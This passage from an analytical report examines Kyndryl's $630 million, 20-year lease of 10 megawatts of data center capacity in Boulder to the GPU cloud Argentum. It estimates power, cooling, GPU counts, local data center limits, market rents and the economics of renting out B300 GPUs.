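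The campus has other computer floors. *IBM's Big Green Data Center in Boulder* (Miller, 2008) reported that the new building brought IBM's total in Boulder to more than 300,000 square feet, making it the company's largest data center in the world. Whiting-Turner's *IBM B009 Data Center Upgrade* describes a construction project at an older data center, in a former storage warehouse. Kyndryl may have inherited some of that space in the spin-off, so Argentum's machines could be in a different building on the campus, or in more than one.

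### How much power the building has

The power figures in Baxtel's entry for the Boulder site almost certainly describe a different IBM data center, in Research Triangle Park, North Carolina. The entry lists about 6 megawatts for the first phase and about 15 for the final design. If those figures did apply to Boulder, a 10-megawatt tenant would need at least part of a later phase.

Joe Dzaluk, an IBM vice president, told eWeek that the North Carolina site was using 6 megawatts and 60,000 square feet and could grow to 15 megawatts and 100,000 square feet. Mission Critical reported the same numbers and also described features that Baxtel lists for Boulder, including outside-air cooling for nearly half the year and expansion in half the usual time. The supposed final design of 100,000 square feet would not fit in Boulder, which has 70,000 square feet of computer floor. Baxtel's compilers probably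 mixed up the two buildings.

There is no published capacity for Boulder, but similar buildings allow a rough estimate. The first phase in North Carolina supplied about 100 watts per square foot, according to DatacenterDynamics. At that density, Boulder's 70,000 square feet would have about 7 megawatts.

Kyndryl's other data centers point to a lower figure. Its annual report doesn't list data center rental as a separate business, but Kyndryl has advertised colocation at several sites through property brokers. The table gives the power and space listed in Kyndryl's flyers for sites in North Carolina, Ohio and Brazil.

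| Site | Designed IT load | Still available | Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research Triangle Park, North Carolina | 3.9 MW | 1.3 MW | 132,000 sq ft of computer floor |
| Columbus, Ohio | 2.3 MW | 1.3 MW | 123,000 sq ft building |
| Brazil | 5.1 MW | 3.0 MW | 64,000 sq ft of computer floor |

Argentum's 10 megawatts is nearly twice the designed load of the largest of these sites and almost as much as all three together. The Boulder building would have about 5.6 megawatts at the Brazilian site's power density and about 2 at the North Carolina site's. A data center in Thornton, about 16 miles away, has more than twice the Boulder building's floor area but uses 3.5 megawatts and has equipment for 7, according to the property broker Marcus & Millichap.

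The 2008 building probably could not originally deliver 10 megawatts of IT power. Kyndryl may have upgraded it since, or it may be combining space from several buildings. It could also have moved other customers out, but by these estimates even an empty building would need new equipment to supply that much.

An upgrade may not require replacing everything. The North Carolina flyer lists eleven generators with a combined output of 27.5 megawatts, and chillers that can remove nearly 14 megawatts of heat. The uninterruptible power supply, the batteries and electronics that power the computers until the generators start, has the least capacity. It has six 750-kilovolt-ampere modules, and without the one kept as a spare, their combined capacity is close to the site's designed load of 3.9 megawatts. If Boulder has similar equipment and a large enough grid connection, Kyndryl could add a lot of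 capacity by installing more batteries and wiring.

Argentum could also install its servers in stages, starting with the power already available while Kyndryl prepares the rest. The companies say installation has begun, so some space must be ready, but the full 10 megawatts may not be.

### Counting the GPUs

Nvidia rates its own eight-GPU B300 server at about 14 kilowatts. Each server also needs a share of the network switches, storage and ordinary computers in the cluster. Allowing 1.5 kilowatts for that share brings the total to 15.5 kilowatts per server, or a little under 2 kilowatts per GPU. Ten megawatts is 10,000 kilowatts, enough for 645 servers, or 5,160 GPUs.

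If the 10 megawatts is the building's total supply, the amount of computing it can support depends on power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data center's total power use divided by the power that reaches the computers. At a PUE of 1.3, the building needs 1.3 megawatts for every megawatt of computing.

Older buildings can do much worse. IBM researchers (Parida, Schultz and colleagues, 2013) put the PUE of a typical data center cooled by chillers (large refrigeration machines) at about 2. Colorado's climate allows much better results. NREL, a federal energy laboratory near Denver, reached 1.13 in a data center cooled mostly with outside air, compared with 3.3 in the one it replaced.

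| What the 10 megawatts covers | PUE | Power for computers | Servers | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers only | Does not matter | 10 MW | 645 | About 5,200 |
| Everything, at NREL's efficiency | 1.13 | 8.8 MW | 570 | About 4,600 |
| Everything, in a good conversion | 1.3 | 7.7 MW | 496 | About 4,000 |
| Everything, in a typical 2013 building | 2 | 5 MW | 322 | About 2,600 |

The first row is the most likely for a colocation contract. The Boulder building's PUE is unknown but probably below 2, because IBM equipped the building to cool its water without running the chillers when the weather allowed. However, GPUs may need a different cooling system from the one IBM installed.

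Servers also rarely draw their full rated power all the time. Inference customers send fewer requests at night, for example, and operators can cap the power that each GPU uses. Argentum might therefore fit somewhat more than 5,200 GPUs into 10 megawatts, but they would run more slowly when every customer is busy. It may take months or years to fill the space, depending on how quickly Argentum finds customers and money for chips.

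### Racks, heat and air

A rack, the cabinet that holds servers, takes up roughly 30 square feet including its share of the aisles. A building that supplies 100 watts per square foot therefore has about 3 kilowatts for the average rack. A single B300 server draws about 14 kilowatts, more than four times that amount, so a rack with two draws about 28 kilowatts and a rack with four draws about 56.

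Floor space therefore hardly matters. At two servers per rack, 645 servers would fill 323 racks and take up about 9,700 square feet, a seventh of the computer floor in the 2008 building. Yet they would need more power than the whole building probably had when it opened.

Some of IBM's data centers from this period had denser areas. Data Center Knowledge (2011) reported a limit of 32 kilowatts per rack at the North Carolina site, just enough for two B300 servers. Parts of the Boulder building may have had a similar limit. IBM advertised "high density" systems there in 2008, but they were dense by the standards of the time. A room designed for a few dense racks also may not be able to cool hundreds of them.

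The simplest way to cool B300s is with air. Fans pull cold air through the servers, and cooling units then remove the heat from the air. At sea level, a 28-kilowatt rack needs about 1.5 cubic meters of air per second if the air warms by 15 degrees Celsius as it passes through. Boulder is about 1,650 meters above sea level, where the air is about 15% thinner, so the same rack would need about 1.8 cubic meters per second. An underfloor system built for 3-kilowatt racks would struggle to deliver that.

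Argentum could put one server in each rack, which would halve the heat per rack and still take up less than a third of the floor. Kyndryl could also enclose the aisles to keep hot and cold air from mixing, or fit the racks with rear doors cooled by chilled water. These fairly ordinary changes would probably be enough for one or two servers per rack.

Four servers per rack would be much easier to cool with liquid than with air. Pumps push the liquid through metal plates on the chips, where it carries heat away far more effectively than air. Kyndryl would need to run pipes to each row of racks and install pumps and heat exchangers, and it would still need air to cool the parts without plates. Server makers sell both air-cooled and liquid-cooled B300 machines, and Argentum has not disclosed which it is using. By contrast, Nvidia's largest GB300 systems, which put 72 GPUs in one rack and draw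 more than 120 kilowatts, require liquid cooling.

Older buildings often have faults that make conversion harder. NREL found that pipes and cables under the floor of its old data center blocked cold air, and that the power supply equipment lost about a fifth of the electricity passing through it. At the warehouse data center in Boulder, according to the contractor Whiting-Turner, IBM hung chilled-water pipes from the roof supports as it added cooling units, until the structure could not carry any more. Whiting-Turner had to upgrade the building while customers' computers were running, and planned each shutdown in detail to protect them. Kyndryl would face similar risks in Boulder if other customers' machines share the power and cooling equipment it needs to change.

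Argentum says the facility is "built for" current GPU systems. IBM equipped the building in 2008, so this can't be literally true of the building as a whole, though it could be true of a recently converted room inside it. Kyndryl could confirm this by stating how many kilowatts it can supply and cool per rack, and how many racks are ready.

### What Tier III adds

The companies describe the building as Tier III, a classification for data centers that can be maintained without shutdowns. This requires spare equipment and more than one route for electricity. The classification doesn't depend on density, so a Tier III data center could be full of 3-kilowatt racks.

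A site that draws 13 megawatts, including cooling, needs six 2.5-megawatt generators to run during a blackout. It needs a seventh in case one is under repair when the power fails. Batteries, pumps and chillers also need spares, which is one reason adding 10 megawatts to an old building is expensive.

It is also unclear who decided that the building is Tier III. The Uptime Institute certifies designs and finished buildings, but companies often use its terms without a certificate. In flyers for its other sites, Kyndryl uses its own "Design Level 3", which it calls "comparable to" Uptime's Tier 3. The Boulder description may be based on the same internal standard. That would not make the building unreliable, but a customer that needs a certified site has reason to ask for the certificate.

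In January, Axios' *Businesses hit hard by Boulder power shutoffs* (2026) reported that the city of Boulder was complaining to Xcel Energy, the local utility, about outages and other problems. A data center with enough generators and fuel can keep working through such outages, even if its customers' offices lose power.

### Why the site suits inference

Inference divides easily into small jobs. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers set during training, needs about a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter. One eight-GPU B300 server has roughly 2.3 terabytes, so it can hold the whole model with room left for the conversations it is processing. With 645 servers, Argentum's customers could run hundreds of copies of such a model, each serving different users. If one server failed, the others could take over its requests.

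Training requires thousands of GPUs to work on the same model and exchange results constantly. The Boulder site could do this, but slowly. A B300 can perform about 2.25 quadrillion 16-bit calculations per second. At 40% of that speed, 5,160 of them would need about eight months for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold for a "frontier" model under California's AI safety law. Using 8-bit calculations could roughly halve the time.

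A leading developer would rarely want to wait that long or have no GPUs left for experiments. The OpenAI data center in Ohio is to have 800 times as much IT power. But smaller developers could train modest models in Boulder or adapt existing ones. Argentum rents out whole servers, so it could take these customers if inference demand were weak.

### Electricity and water

At a PUE of 1.3, the Boulder machines would use about 114,000 megawatt-hours a year at full load. When the building opened, IBM was buying just over 1,000 megawatt-hours of wind power a year to help run it, about 1% of that.

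Ten megawatts is small for a new data center in Colorado. Colorado Municipal League's *Research Corner* puts the average at 18 to 40 megawatts, and The Colorado Sun (2023) reported plans for 177 megawatts at a site in Aurora, next to Denver. By the League's comparison, 10 megawatts could power around 5,000 homes. Some utilities begin to apply special terms at around that size.

Xcel is introducing such terms. State regulators told it to create a separate tariff for very large customers because they worried that data centers would raise other people's bills, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). Xcel expects these customers to account for two-thirds of its new demand and says it needs 950 megawatts of new generation to serve them over five years. Axios' *How a large load tariff could work for Xcel* (2026) reported that the proposal, which Xcel submitted for approval in April, would set rates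 and conditions so that large users pay their own costs. Regulators have considered nonrefundable deposits, contracts of up to 15 years and fees for leaving early, according to the trade site Construction Owners.

Other Colorado utilities set their threshold for large customers near 10 megawatts. Platte River Power Authority's *Large loads* applies the term to customers that need more than that, and Colorado Springs Utilities has a special rate that starts at about the same level. Its large customers must sign for at least 10 years and pay partly for the power they reserved, even if they use less. Similar terms in Boulder would be expensive for a GPU cloud that fills its racks slowly. If the threshold there were 10 megawatts, cooling could put the building over it, since 10 megawatts of computers might draw 13 megawatts from the grid.

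Kyndryl may avoid the new tariff because the building already has an electricity supply and Xcel designed the tariff for new loads. This is more likely if Argentum is replacing customers who have left than if Kyndryl needs a much larger connection. If Kyndryl holds the account with Xcel, it would remain responsible for any long commitment to the utility even if Argentum failed.

Water use depends on the cooling system. Baxtel has a photograph of a cooling tower at the Boulder site, and cooling towers remove heat by evaporating water. If all the heat from 10 megawatts of computers left this way, the tower would evaporate roughly 95,000 gallons a day. It could evaporate less in winter, when cold air carries away more of the heat. Kyndryl could save water by using dry coolers, which work like a car's radiator, but they usually need more electricity in hot weather. The Colorado General Assembly's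 research staff say data centers' environmental effects are uncertain partly because operators report little about their electricity and water use.

### Local limits on data centers

A week before the announcement, Boulder County commissioners voted unanimously to limit data centers to 50 kilowatts, according to *Boulder County Commissioners ban large-scale data centers* (VandenEinde, 2026). That is enough for three B300 servers. Argentum and Kyndryl had some warning, because the county had already paused new data centers and *Boulder County could rewrite data center regs* (Thomas, 2026) reported on the proposed changes on 4 November.

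The limit probably does not cover Kyndryl's building. According to BizWest's *Boulder County OKs new data-center regs* (2026), it applies only to development in the county outside city and town boundaries. GlobeSt reported that the city of Boulder gave IBM a $100,000 rebate of fees and taxes for the 2008 project, which suggests that the site is inside the city. Even if it is outside the city, planning rules often let existing uses continue, though they may restrict expansion.

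Other places near Denver have adopted or considered limits this year:

- Denver's city council approved a one-year moratorium in May. Baxtel's summary says it stops the city from accepting or approving zoning permits and site plans for new data centers, with some exceptions.
- Fort Lupton, a small city northeast of Denver, gave initial approval in October to a pause of up to a year on applications for data centers of 5 megawatts or more, according to The NoCo Herald's *Fort Lupton advances pause on 5-megawatt-plus data-center applications* (2026).
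- Aurora's council rejected a moratorium in October and then passed one in November that lasts through September 2027.

Denver's and Aurora's rules show how hard it has become to build a data center in the region, though they don't apply in Boulder. A new 10-megawatt site would be too large for unincorporated Boulder County, and in Fort Lupton it would fall under the city's proposed pause.

Residents have pushed for these limits. After Aurora's council rejected a moratorium in October, one resident told its members, "We needed this moratorium and you all failed us" (Harford, 2026, *Aurora lawmakers reject data center moratorium amid resident calls of 'shame'*). Four weeks later, the council passed one through September 2027 (Harford, 2026, *Aurora City Council passes data center moratorium through September 2027*). Environmental and health concerns led local governments in Colorado to pause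 development while they worked out what rules they wanted (Wilson, 2026, *Local governments in Colorado enact moratoriums on data centers*).

Xcel's chief executive, Bob Frenzel, told S&P Global that the company could serve data centers and keep cutting emissions because of its geographic advantages. Boulder has reason to be skeptical. In 2020 the city gave up trying to create a public utility in return for Xcel's promises on clean energy, including help toward 100% renewable electricity by 2030. Axios reported that Xcel then missed its main emissions milestones in 2022 and 2024.

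Reusing an existing building answers some of the objections. It takes no new land and needs less construction, and the new servers may replace computers that were already using power. But 10 megawatts of GPUs use the same electricity in an old building as in a new one, and cooling them may take more if the old system is inefficient. If Argentum's servers draw much more power than the machines they replace, nearby residents and other Xcel customers could reasonably have the same concerns.

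Even in a reused building, new generators, cooling towers or electrical equipment may need city or state permits. Colorado's air pollution regulators have accused the company QTS of putting up two data center buildings in Aurora without the required air permits, according to Baxtel. Kyndryl could face similar requirements if it needs more diesel generators to back up Argentum's machines.

These limits make a working data center in Boulder more valuable, because competitors can't easily build another one nearby. They could also hinder the expansion that Argentum and Kyndryl say they want. Adding GPUs to the existing buildings may require only upgrades and more power from Xcel, but a new building just outside the city could hold no more than three B300 servers.

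## How the price compares with data center rents

Data center landlords usually quote rent in dollars per kilowatt per month. If Argentum pays the same amount every month for 20 years, its rent is:

$630,000,000 ÷ (10,000 kilowatts × 240 months) = $262.50 per kilowatt-month

The price is $3.15 million per megawatt each year, or about $263 per kilowatt-month. The average US rent for a tenant of Argentum's size was $156 per kilowatt-month at the end of 2025, so Argentum seems to be paying about two-thirds more than the market. Part of the gap probably comes from how the total spreads rent over 20 years, and part may come from services that an ordinary rent leaves out.

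### Turning the total into a first-year rent

An escalator makes the first year cheaper than the average. If the rent rises by a fraction *g* each year for *n* years, the first year's payment is:

First payment = total × *g* ÷ ((1 + *g*)<sup>*n*</sup> − 1)

If payments rise 3% a year over 20 years, the first year's payment is about $23.4 million, or $195 per kilowatt-month. This figure is better for comparison with advertised rents, because landlords advertise the starting price and add the increases in the lease.

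Present value shows what the payments are worth today. For equal yearly payments and a discount rate *r*, the formula is:

Present value = yearly payment × (1 − (1 + *r*)<sup>−*n*</sup>) ÷ *r*

At a 10% discount rate, the $31.5 million due after one year is worth $28.6 million today, and the $31.5 million due after 20 years is worth $4.7 million. The 20 payments together are worth about $268 million. An escalator lowers the present value further because it shifts money to later years.

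| Yearly increase | First-year rent per kW-month | Final-year rent per kW-month | Present value at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $262.50 | $262.50 | $268 million |
| 3% | $195 | $343 | $245 million |
| 4% | $176 | $371 | $238 million |
| 5% | $159 | $401 | $231 million |

The right discount rate depends on how likely Argentum is to pay. The US government was paying 5.29% on ten-year debt at the end of September (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Rate Hike Lands Where the Lease and the Loan Disagree*), and Argentum is a riskier debtor. CBRE, a property services firm, reported that investors accepted 6.25% in the spring on bonds for an Indiana campus leased entirely to Fluidstack. At that rate the Boulder payments would be worth about $354 million, but Argentum is younger than Fluidstack and interest rates have risen since the spring, so 10% seems closer to the right rate.

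Construction costs are another way to judge the price. CBRE put the average cost of the most demanding new data centers at $14 million to $16 million per megawatt this year, or $140 million to $160 million for 10 megawatts. At a 10% discount rate, Argentum's equal payments would cover that and leave more than $100 million for staff, upkeep, any electricity Kyndryl has to buy, and profit. Kyndryl already has a building, so it should spend less than a developer building on bare land.

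### What the rent surveys measure

The $156 average comes from Batson (2026), in *North America Data Center Report*, a survey by JLL, another property services firm. It covers deals of 5 to 20 megawatts and excludes electricity. Bigger tenants get lower prices:

| Size of deal | Average rent per kW-month, end of 2025 | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Under 250 kW | $334 | Included |
| 250 kW to 1 MW | $201 | Extra |
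| 1 to 5 MW | $167 | Extra |
| 5 to 20 MW | $156 | Extra |
| Over 20 MW | $141 | Extra |

Average asking rents have risen since, by 8.3% in the first half of 2026 for tenants seeking 3 to 10 megawatts and by 6.7% for larger tenants, according to CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026). Argentum's 10 megawatts is on the boundary between those groups. Applying either increase to JLL's $156 gives a mid-2026 rent of about $168. This is a rough estimate because CBRE's increases cover only eight major markets, not including Denver, and the two firms use different samples.

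These prices are mostly asking rents, which can differ from what tenants pay. CBRE collects quoted rates for space that meets Tier III requirements or has one spare unit for each group of essential machines, so its rates are a fair match for Boulder. But asking-rent surveys miss many of the largest deals, because landlords often let big blocks privately before they finish building. Asking rents can also stay flat when a market has almost nothing left to let. Discounts probably don't create a large gap between asking rents and what tenants pay at the moment, since Batson found that landlords were offering few or none.

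Asking rents are below $195 even in Northern Virginia, the country's largest data center market and one of the tightest. Only 0.2% of capacity there was vacant in mid-2026, and landlords were asking $160 to $185 for 10 megawatts or more, according to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*, a trade-press account of the survey.

### Rents around Denver

Denver is a small market where rents are below the national average. In mid-2025, landlords in Denver and Colorado Springs were asking $125 to $145 per kilowatt-month for 1 to 5 megawatts, according to JLL's *North America Data Center Report* (2025), which printed the unit as kilowatt-hours, evidently by mistake. That was 8% to 20% below the North American average of $157 for that size. If the same discount applies to the $168 estimate, 10 megawatts near Denver would now rent for about $134 to $155 per kilowatt-month.

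That estimate may be too low for a block as large as Argentum's. JLL counted 24 vacant megawatts in the region, 19% of the total. Argentum's 10 megawatts would have taken more than two-fifths of that vacant capacity, which was spread over many buildings. Only two colocation sites in the Denver market offered large amounts of power and space, according to CBRE's *North America Data Center Trends H1 2025* (2025). The new local limits on construction should also help existing landlords raise prices.

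The rent may also include some of Kyndryl's conversion costs. In late 2025, CBRE found that landlords could charge more for buildings with liquid cooling and high-density racks than for conventional ones. If Kyndryl spent $30 million preparing the Boulder site and recovered it over 20 years at 8% interest, that would add about $25 per kilowatt-month to the rent.

Argentum's youth is another reason for a high price. Batson reported that early-stage tenants commonly pay more because the landlord takes a bigger risk, and that a guarantee from a stronger company can lower the rent. Loan rates suggest the size of this premium. Interest rates on construction loans are about two to three percentage points higher when the building is let to a tenant without strong credit, according to *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (Steele, 2026). On a $150 million building financed entirely with debt,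 the difference is $3 million to $4.5 million a year, or $25 to $38 per kilowatt-month. Kyndryl may not have borrowed anything for Boulder, but a competing developer would need to add roughly this much to the rent for a tenant like Argentum.

The $195 rent is $27 above the national estimate and about $40 to $61 above the Denver estimate. A risk premium could explain the first gap by itself, and risk and conversion costs together could explain most or all of the second.

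### How much electricity could change the comparison

JLL put the electricity price for Denver colocation sites at 6.4 cents per kilowatt-hour in mid-2025, and Batson put Colorado's commercial rate at about 6 cents at the end of the year. These averages give only an approximate bill for Boulder, because Xcel's charge would depend on the site's peak demand and when it uses electricity, as well as how much it uses in total.

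At full load and a PUE of 1.3, the Boulder machines would use 114,000 megawatt-hours a year. At 6.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost $7.3 million a year, or $61 per kilowatt-month. If the price includes electricity, subtracting that cost lowers the level rent for space and services from $262.50 to about $202, and the starting point of the escalating rent from $195 to about $135.

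In an inefficient building with a PUE of 2, the electricity bill for the same computers would be about $11.2 million a year, or $93 per kilowatt-month. Kyndryl would pay the extra cost, nearly $4 million a year, if its price to Argentum were all-inclusive. Argentum would pay it if it were charged for metered power, including its share of the cooling.

Electricity prices could also change a lot over 20 years. US commercial rates rose by nearly 30% in the five years to mid-2025, according to JLL. If they kept rising at that pace, an annual bill of $7.3 million would grow to about $21 million by the end of the agreement. Kyndryl would take a large risk if it promised to cover that from a level payment of $31.5 million a year.

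This is one reason landlords usually bill electricity separately. According to CBRE, rent traditionally covers some building costs, and the tenant pays for electricity on top. Some landlords now use triple-net leases, under which the tenant also pays for taxes, insurance and upkeep.

Tenants billed separately for electricity may still pay for power they don't use. CBRE reported that more US landlords were charging for a minimum of 60% to 85% of the power a tenant had reserved. Under such a minimum, with a full-load bill of $7.3 million, Argentum would owe $4.4 million to $6.2 million a year for electricity even if most of its racks were empty.

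### What other AI tenants pay

Surveys consist mostly of asking prices, but several landlords have announced the value of signed leases with GPU clouds. Five of the large leases provide a check on the survey figures. Applied Digital, a data center developer, and Core Scientific, a Bitcoin miner, have leased space to CoreWeave, one of the largest GPU clouds. TeraWulf, Cipher Mining and Hut 8, which also have roots in Bitcoin mining, have leased space to Fluidstack. The table uses the values announced in 2025, before any later expansions.

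| Landlord and tenant | IT power | Term | Contract value | Per MW-year | Average per kW-month | First-year rent with a 3% escalator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Digital and CoreWeave | 250 MW | 15 years | $7.0 billion | $1.87 million | $156 | $125 |
| TeraWulf and Fluidstack | 200 MW | 10 years | $3.7 billion | $1.85 million | $154 | $134 |
| Cipher Mining and Fluidstack | 168 MW | 10 years | $3.0 billion | $1.79 million | $149 | $130 |
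| Hut 8 and Fluidstack | 245 MW | 15 years | $7.0 billion | $1.90 million | $159 | $128 |
| Core Scientific and CoreWeave | 590 MW | 12 years | $10.2 billion | $1.44 million | $120 | $102 |
| Kyndryl and Argentum | 10 MW | 20 years | $630 million | $3.15 million | $262.50 | $195 |

The last column matters because the leases differ in length. A 3% escalator raises the average rent more over 20 years than over 10, even if both leases start at the same rent. Hut 8 disclosed a 3% escalator, and the table assumes the same rate for the others. On that basis, Argentum's starting rent is roughly 45% to 55% higher than the first four in the table, while its average rent is 65% to 76% higher.

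The landlords in these deals provide buildings with power and cooling systems, and the tenants bring their own GPUs. Tenants generally pay for electricity on top of the rent. Hut 8's lease is triple net. Core Scientific's rent is the lowest partly because CoreWeave agreed to pay most of the cost of converting the buildings.

Argentum would expect to pay more than these tenants because it is taking far less space. In Batson's survey, tenants of 5 to 20 megawatts paid about 11% more than those above 20 megawatts. Rents have also risen about 9% a year. Adjusting a starting rent of $130 for both gives about $157, which is close to the survey estimates but about $38 below Argentum's $195.

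Google agreed to back part of Fluidstack's obligations in its leases with TeraWulf and Cipher and also supported the Hut 8 lease, so those landlords could charge less for the risk that their tenant would fail. Argentum has not disclosed any similar support. Kyndryl is also running the data center for Argentum and may provide more staff and services than a triple-net landlord does.

The 20-year term is unusually long, though not unique. The average lease in Phoenix has lengthened to only about seven years, according to Data Center Frontier, and the five GPU cloud leases run for 10 to 15 years. *NVIDIA backs Ohio AI campus for OpenAI at PORTS-Pike* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that OpenAI's planned campus in Ohio also has a 20-year horizon. But that arrangement covers land, power and building shells, which should stay useful for longer than the cooling and electrical equipment inside a data center.

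A long lease can be valuable to a tenant when rents are rising. Digital Realty, a large landlord, recently renewed big leases at rents 66.7% higher than before, according to Global Data Center Hub. Argentum would avoid such an increase in Boulder, but it could end up paying more than the market rate if rents fell.

### Why the IBM and Together AI contract is not comparable

IBM's $240 million agreement with Together AI also involves B300 systems for inference, but its price is hard to compare with Argentum's. IBM's price has to cover the GPUs, the network that connects them, cloud services and electricity as well as the building, while Argentum must pay for its GPUs separately.

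The contracts also differ in length. IBM expects the cluster to be available in the first quarter of 2027 but gave no end date for the agreement. GPUs lose value quickly, so a cloud provider normally tries to recover their cost within a few years. If the contract lasted five years, Together AI would pay $48 million a year, about one and a half times Argentum's average payment. Discounted at 10%, the IBM contract would then be worth about $182 million and the Boulder one $268 million, a much smaller difference than between their headline values.

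Neither IBM nor Reuters' *IBM, Together AI ink $240 million deal for Nvidia-powered AI inference cluster* (2026) gave the number of GPUs or the amount of power, so we cannot calculate a price per kilowatt. It would mostly reflect the cost of the computers anyway. If IBM disclosed the size of the cluster, the contract would be more useful as a guide to what Argentum might charge its own customers.

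### Which explanations of the price fit the market

The two most important unknowns are whether the rent rises each year and whether it includes electricity. The table compares the four combinations with the estimated market rent of $168, which excludes electricity.

| Payment terms | First-year rent excluding electricity | Compared with $168 | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level, electricity extra | $262.50 | 56% higher | Poor |
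| Level, electricity included | About $202 | 20% higher | Possible |
| 3% escalator, electricity extra | $195 | 16% higher | Good |
| 3% escalator, electricity included | About $135 | 20% lower | Possible |

The third combination is the most likely because Batson found that most new leases had annual increases of 3% or more, and landlords usually charge separately for electricity. The remaining premium is about what a landlord might want from a small, new tenant in a converted building. With a 4% annual increase, the starting rent would fall to $176, within 5% of the estimated average.

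The price is hard to explain if the rent stays the same every year and excludes electricity. Argentum would be paying about $11.3 million a year more than the market rent, enough to repay an investment of about $111 million over 20 years at 8% interest. That is most of the cost of building a new 10-megawatt data center. Kyndryl could justify such a price only with a very expensive upgrade or services well beyond those of an ordinary landlord.

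An all-inclusive price is harder to rule out. Sugue reported that Kyndryl would provide "facility capacity and data centre operations", which is consistent with almost any split of the electricity bill. With an escalator, such a price would be close to the bottom of the estimated range for Denver and a good deal for Argentum, but Kyndryl would have reason to avoid taking on the risk of changing power prices for 20 years.

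The rent per kilowatt also depends on what the 10 megawatts refers to. If it is the building's total supply and the PUE is 1.3, only 7.7 megawatts would reach the computers. The starting rent with a 3% escalator would then be $254 a month per usable kilowatt, or about $193 if the price included electricity. Only the $193 figure is near the market. If the $630 million already covers an expansion, the rent would be lower. For example, Argentum would pay a flat $175 per kilowatt if it used 10 megawatts for the first ten years and 20 megawatts for the next ten.

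The price is therefore no reason to think that the $630 million is inflated or includes GPUs. Argentum is probably paying somewhat more than an established tenant would, but the premium could disappear fairly soon. Batson expects rents to grow by about 7% a year through 2030. At that pace, a market rent of $168 would reach $220 in four years, matching a Boulder rent that started at $195 and rose by 3% a year. If the AI boom faded before then, Argentum would still owe the higher rent.

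## Whether rented chips can pay the rent for 20 years

Argentum could easily pay Kyndryl at the prices B300s were fetching in late November 2026. Renting out 5,000 of them for 80% of the year would bring in about $380 million, while the building, electricity, staff and loan payments would cost roughly $154 million. But those prices come from a shortage, and long contracts usually pay less. At the price Argentum's Polish contracts seem to imply, the same site would lose about $21 million a year. The agreement also lasts about four times as long as a set of chips, so Argentum will have to keep raising money for new ones.

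### A yearly account for the site

A simple account of the site looks like this:

Yearly result = GPUs × 8,760 hours × share of hours rented × price per GPU-hour − rent − electricity − staff and upkeep − loan payments

Ten megawatts can power slightly more than 5,000 GPUs. If Argentum ran 5,000 of them and rented them out 80% of the time, it would sell about 35 million GPU-hours a year. If its own rent were spread evenly over the 20 years, it would pay $31.5 million a year, or $0.90 per GPU-hour sold.

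The chips cost much more than the building. Hashrate Index's *Announcement*, an undated post from the hardware seller Luxor, gives a median asking price of $544,280 for an eight-GPU B300 server, with offers from $399,999 to $682,000. The US price may now be a little higher. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports Chinese asking prices of up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price, implying a US price of about $570,000 to $680,000.

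At Luxor's median, 625 servers would cost $340 million. Networking and storage might add 15%, for a total of about $391 million. If Argentum borrowed all of it for five years at 10% interest, it would pay lenders $103 million a year. The table also includes $7 million for electricity, based on the earlier estimate for the building, and $12 million for staff, repairs, software and insurance. The $12 million is a guess, about 3% of the cluster's cost.

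| Yearly cost | Amount | Per GPU-hour sold |
|---|---|---|
| Rent to Kyndryl | $31.5 million | $0.90 |
| Electricity | $7 million | $0.20 |
| Staff and upkeep | $12 million | $0.34 |
| Loan payments | $103.2 million | $2.95 |
| Total | $153.7 million | $4.39 |

Argentum therefore needs about $4.39 per GPU-hour to break even, and two-thirds of that goes to lenders. With the cheapest servers on Luxor's list it would need $3.61, and with the most expensive $5.13. If customers rented only 60% of the hours, the break-even price would rise to $5.85. A 3% rent escalator would initially lower the break-even price to $4.16, because the opening rent would be lower.

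The interest rate matters too, though less than the number of hours sold. According to *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026), CoreWeave pays 7% on 96% of its debt because most of its active customers have top credit ratings. Investors now want 15% to 16% on CoreWeave's ordinary bonds. Argentum's break-even price would be $4.16 at 7% and $4.77 at 15%. Argentum is unlikely to borrow at 7% because its customers reportedly lack investment-grade ratings.

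These figures help explain why Argentum might accept an above-market rent. The likely premium of $27 per kilowatt-month adds only about nine cents to the cost of each GPU-hour. At late-November prices, one month of rentals would bring in nearly $32 million, about as much as Kyndryl charges for a year. A tenant with customers waiting would therefore lose more from a short delay than from the higher rent.

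### What a B300 rents for

The B300's rental price depends heavily on who is renting it and for how long. In October, Thunder Compute, a cloud provider that tracks its competitors' prices, found public on-demand rates, which let customers start and stop when they like, from $7.10 per GPU-hour at Modal to $17.80 at Amazon Web Services. On 28 November, the price was $10.85 after falling 5.7% in a week, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The B200, the B300's immediate predecessor, was at $9.52.

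Large customers negotiate lower prices. Compute Desk's *What does a B300 cost?*, an analysis of private deals, found that buyers paid an average of $4.03 for a B300 in April, when the listed price was $5.20. The same 22% discount would reduce November's $10.85 to about $8.46.

The table uses these prices and assumes that customers rent 80% of the hours.

| Price per GPU-hour | Where it comes from | Yearly income | After all costs |
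|---|---|---|---|
| $3.79 | Polish contracts, if they run five years | $133 million | −$21 million |
| $4.03 | Private deals, April 2026 | $141 million | −$12 million |
| $7.10 | Lowest public rate found in October | $249 million | $95 million |
| $8.46 | Late-November price less 22% | $296 million | $143 million |
| $10.85 | Late-November price | $380 million | $226 million |

The Polish figure comes from dividing the $7.8 billion of contracts by the hours that the GPUs could run in five years:

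$7,800,000,000 ÷ (47,000 GPUs × 43,800 hours) = $3.79 per GPU-hour

This price is a useful benchmark because it may be close to what Argentum's own customers agreed to pay. If the contracts last only three years, the price is $6.31. Argentum says its customers must pay for hours they don't use. If they paid for every hour at $3.79, Boulder would take in $166 million and have about $12 million left after costs. It would lose money if customers paid for less than 93% of the hours.

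### How the price indices work

Several companies now publish daily or hourly GPU rental prices, but their figures for the same chip can differ widely. In early December, a B200 was $8.92 an hour on Ornn's index and $6.62 on SemiAnalysis's, according to Сизов (2026), *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*. Over three months, Ornn's price had risen 40% and SemiAnalysis's 20%.

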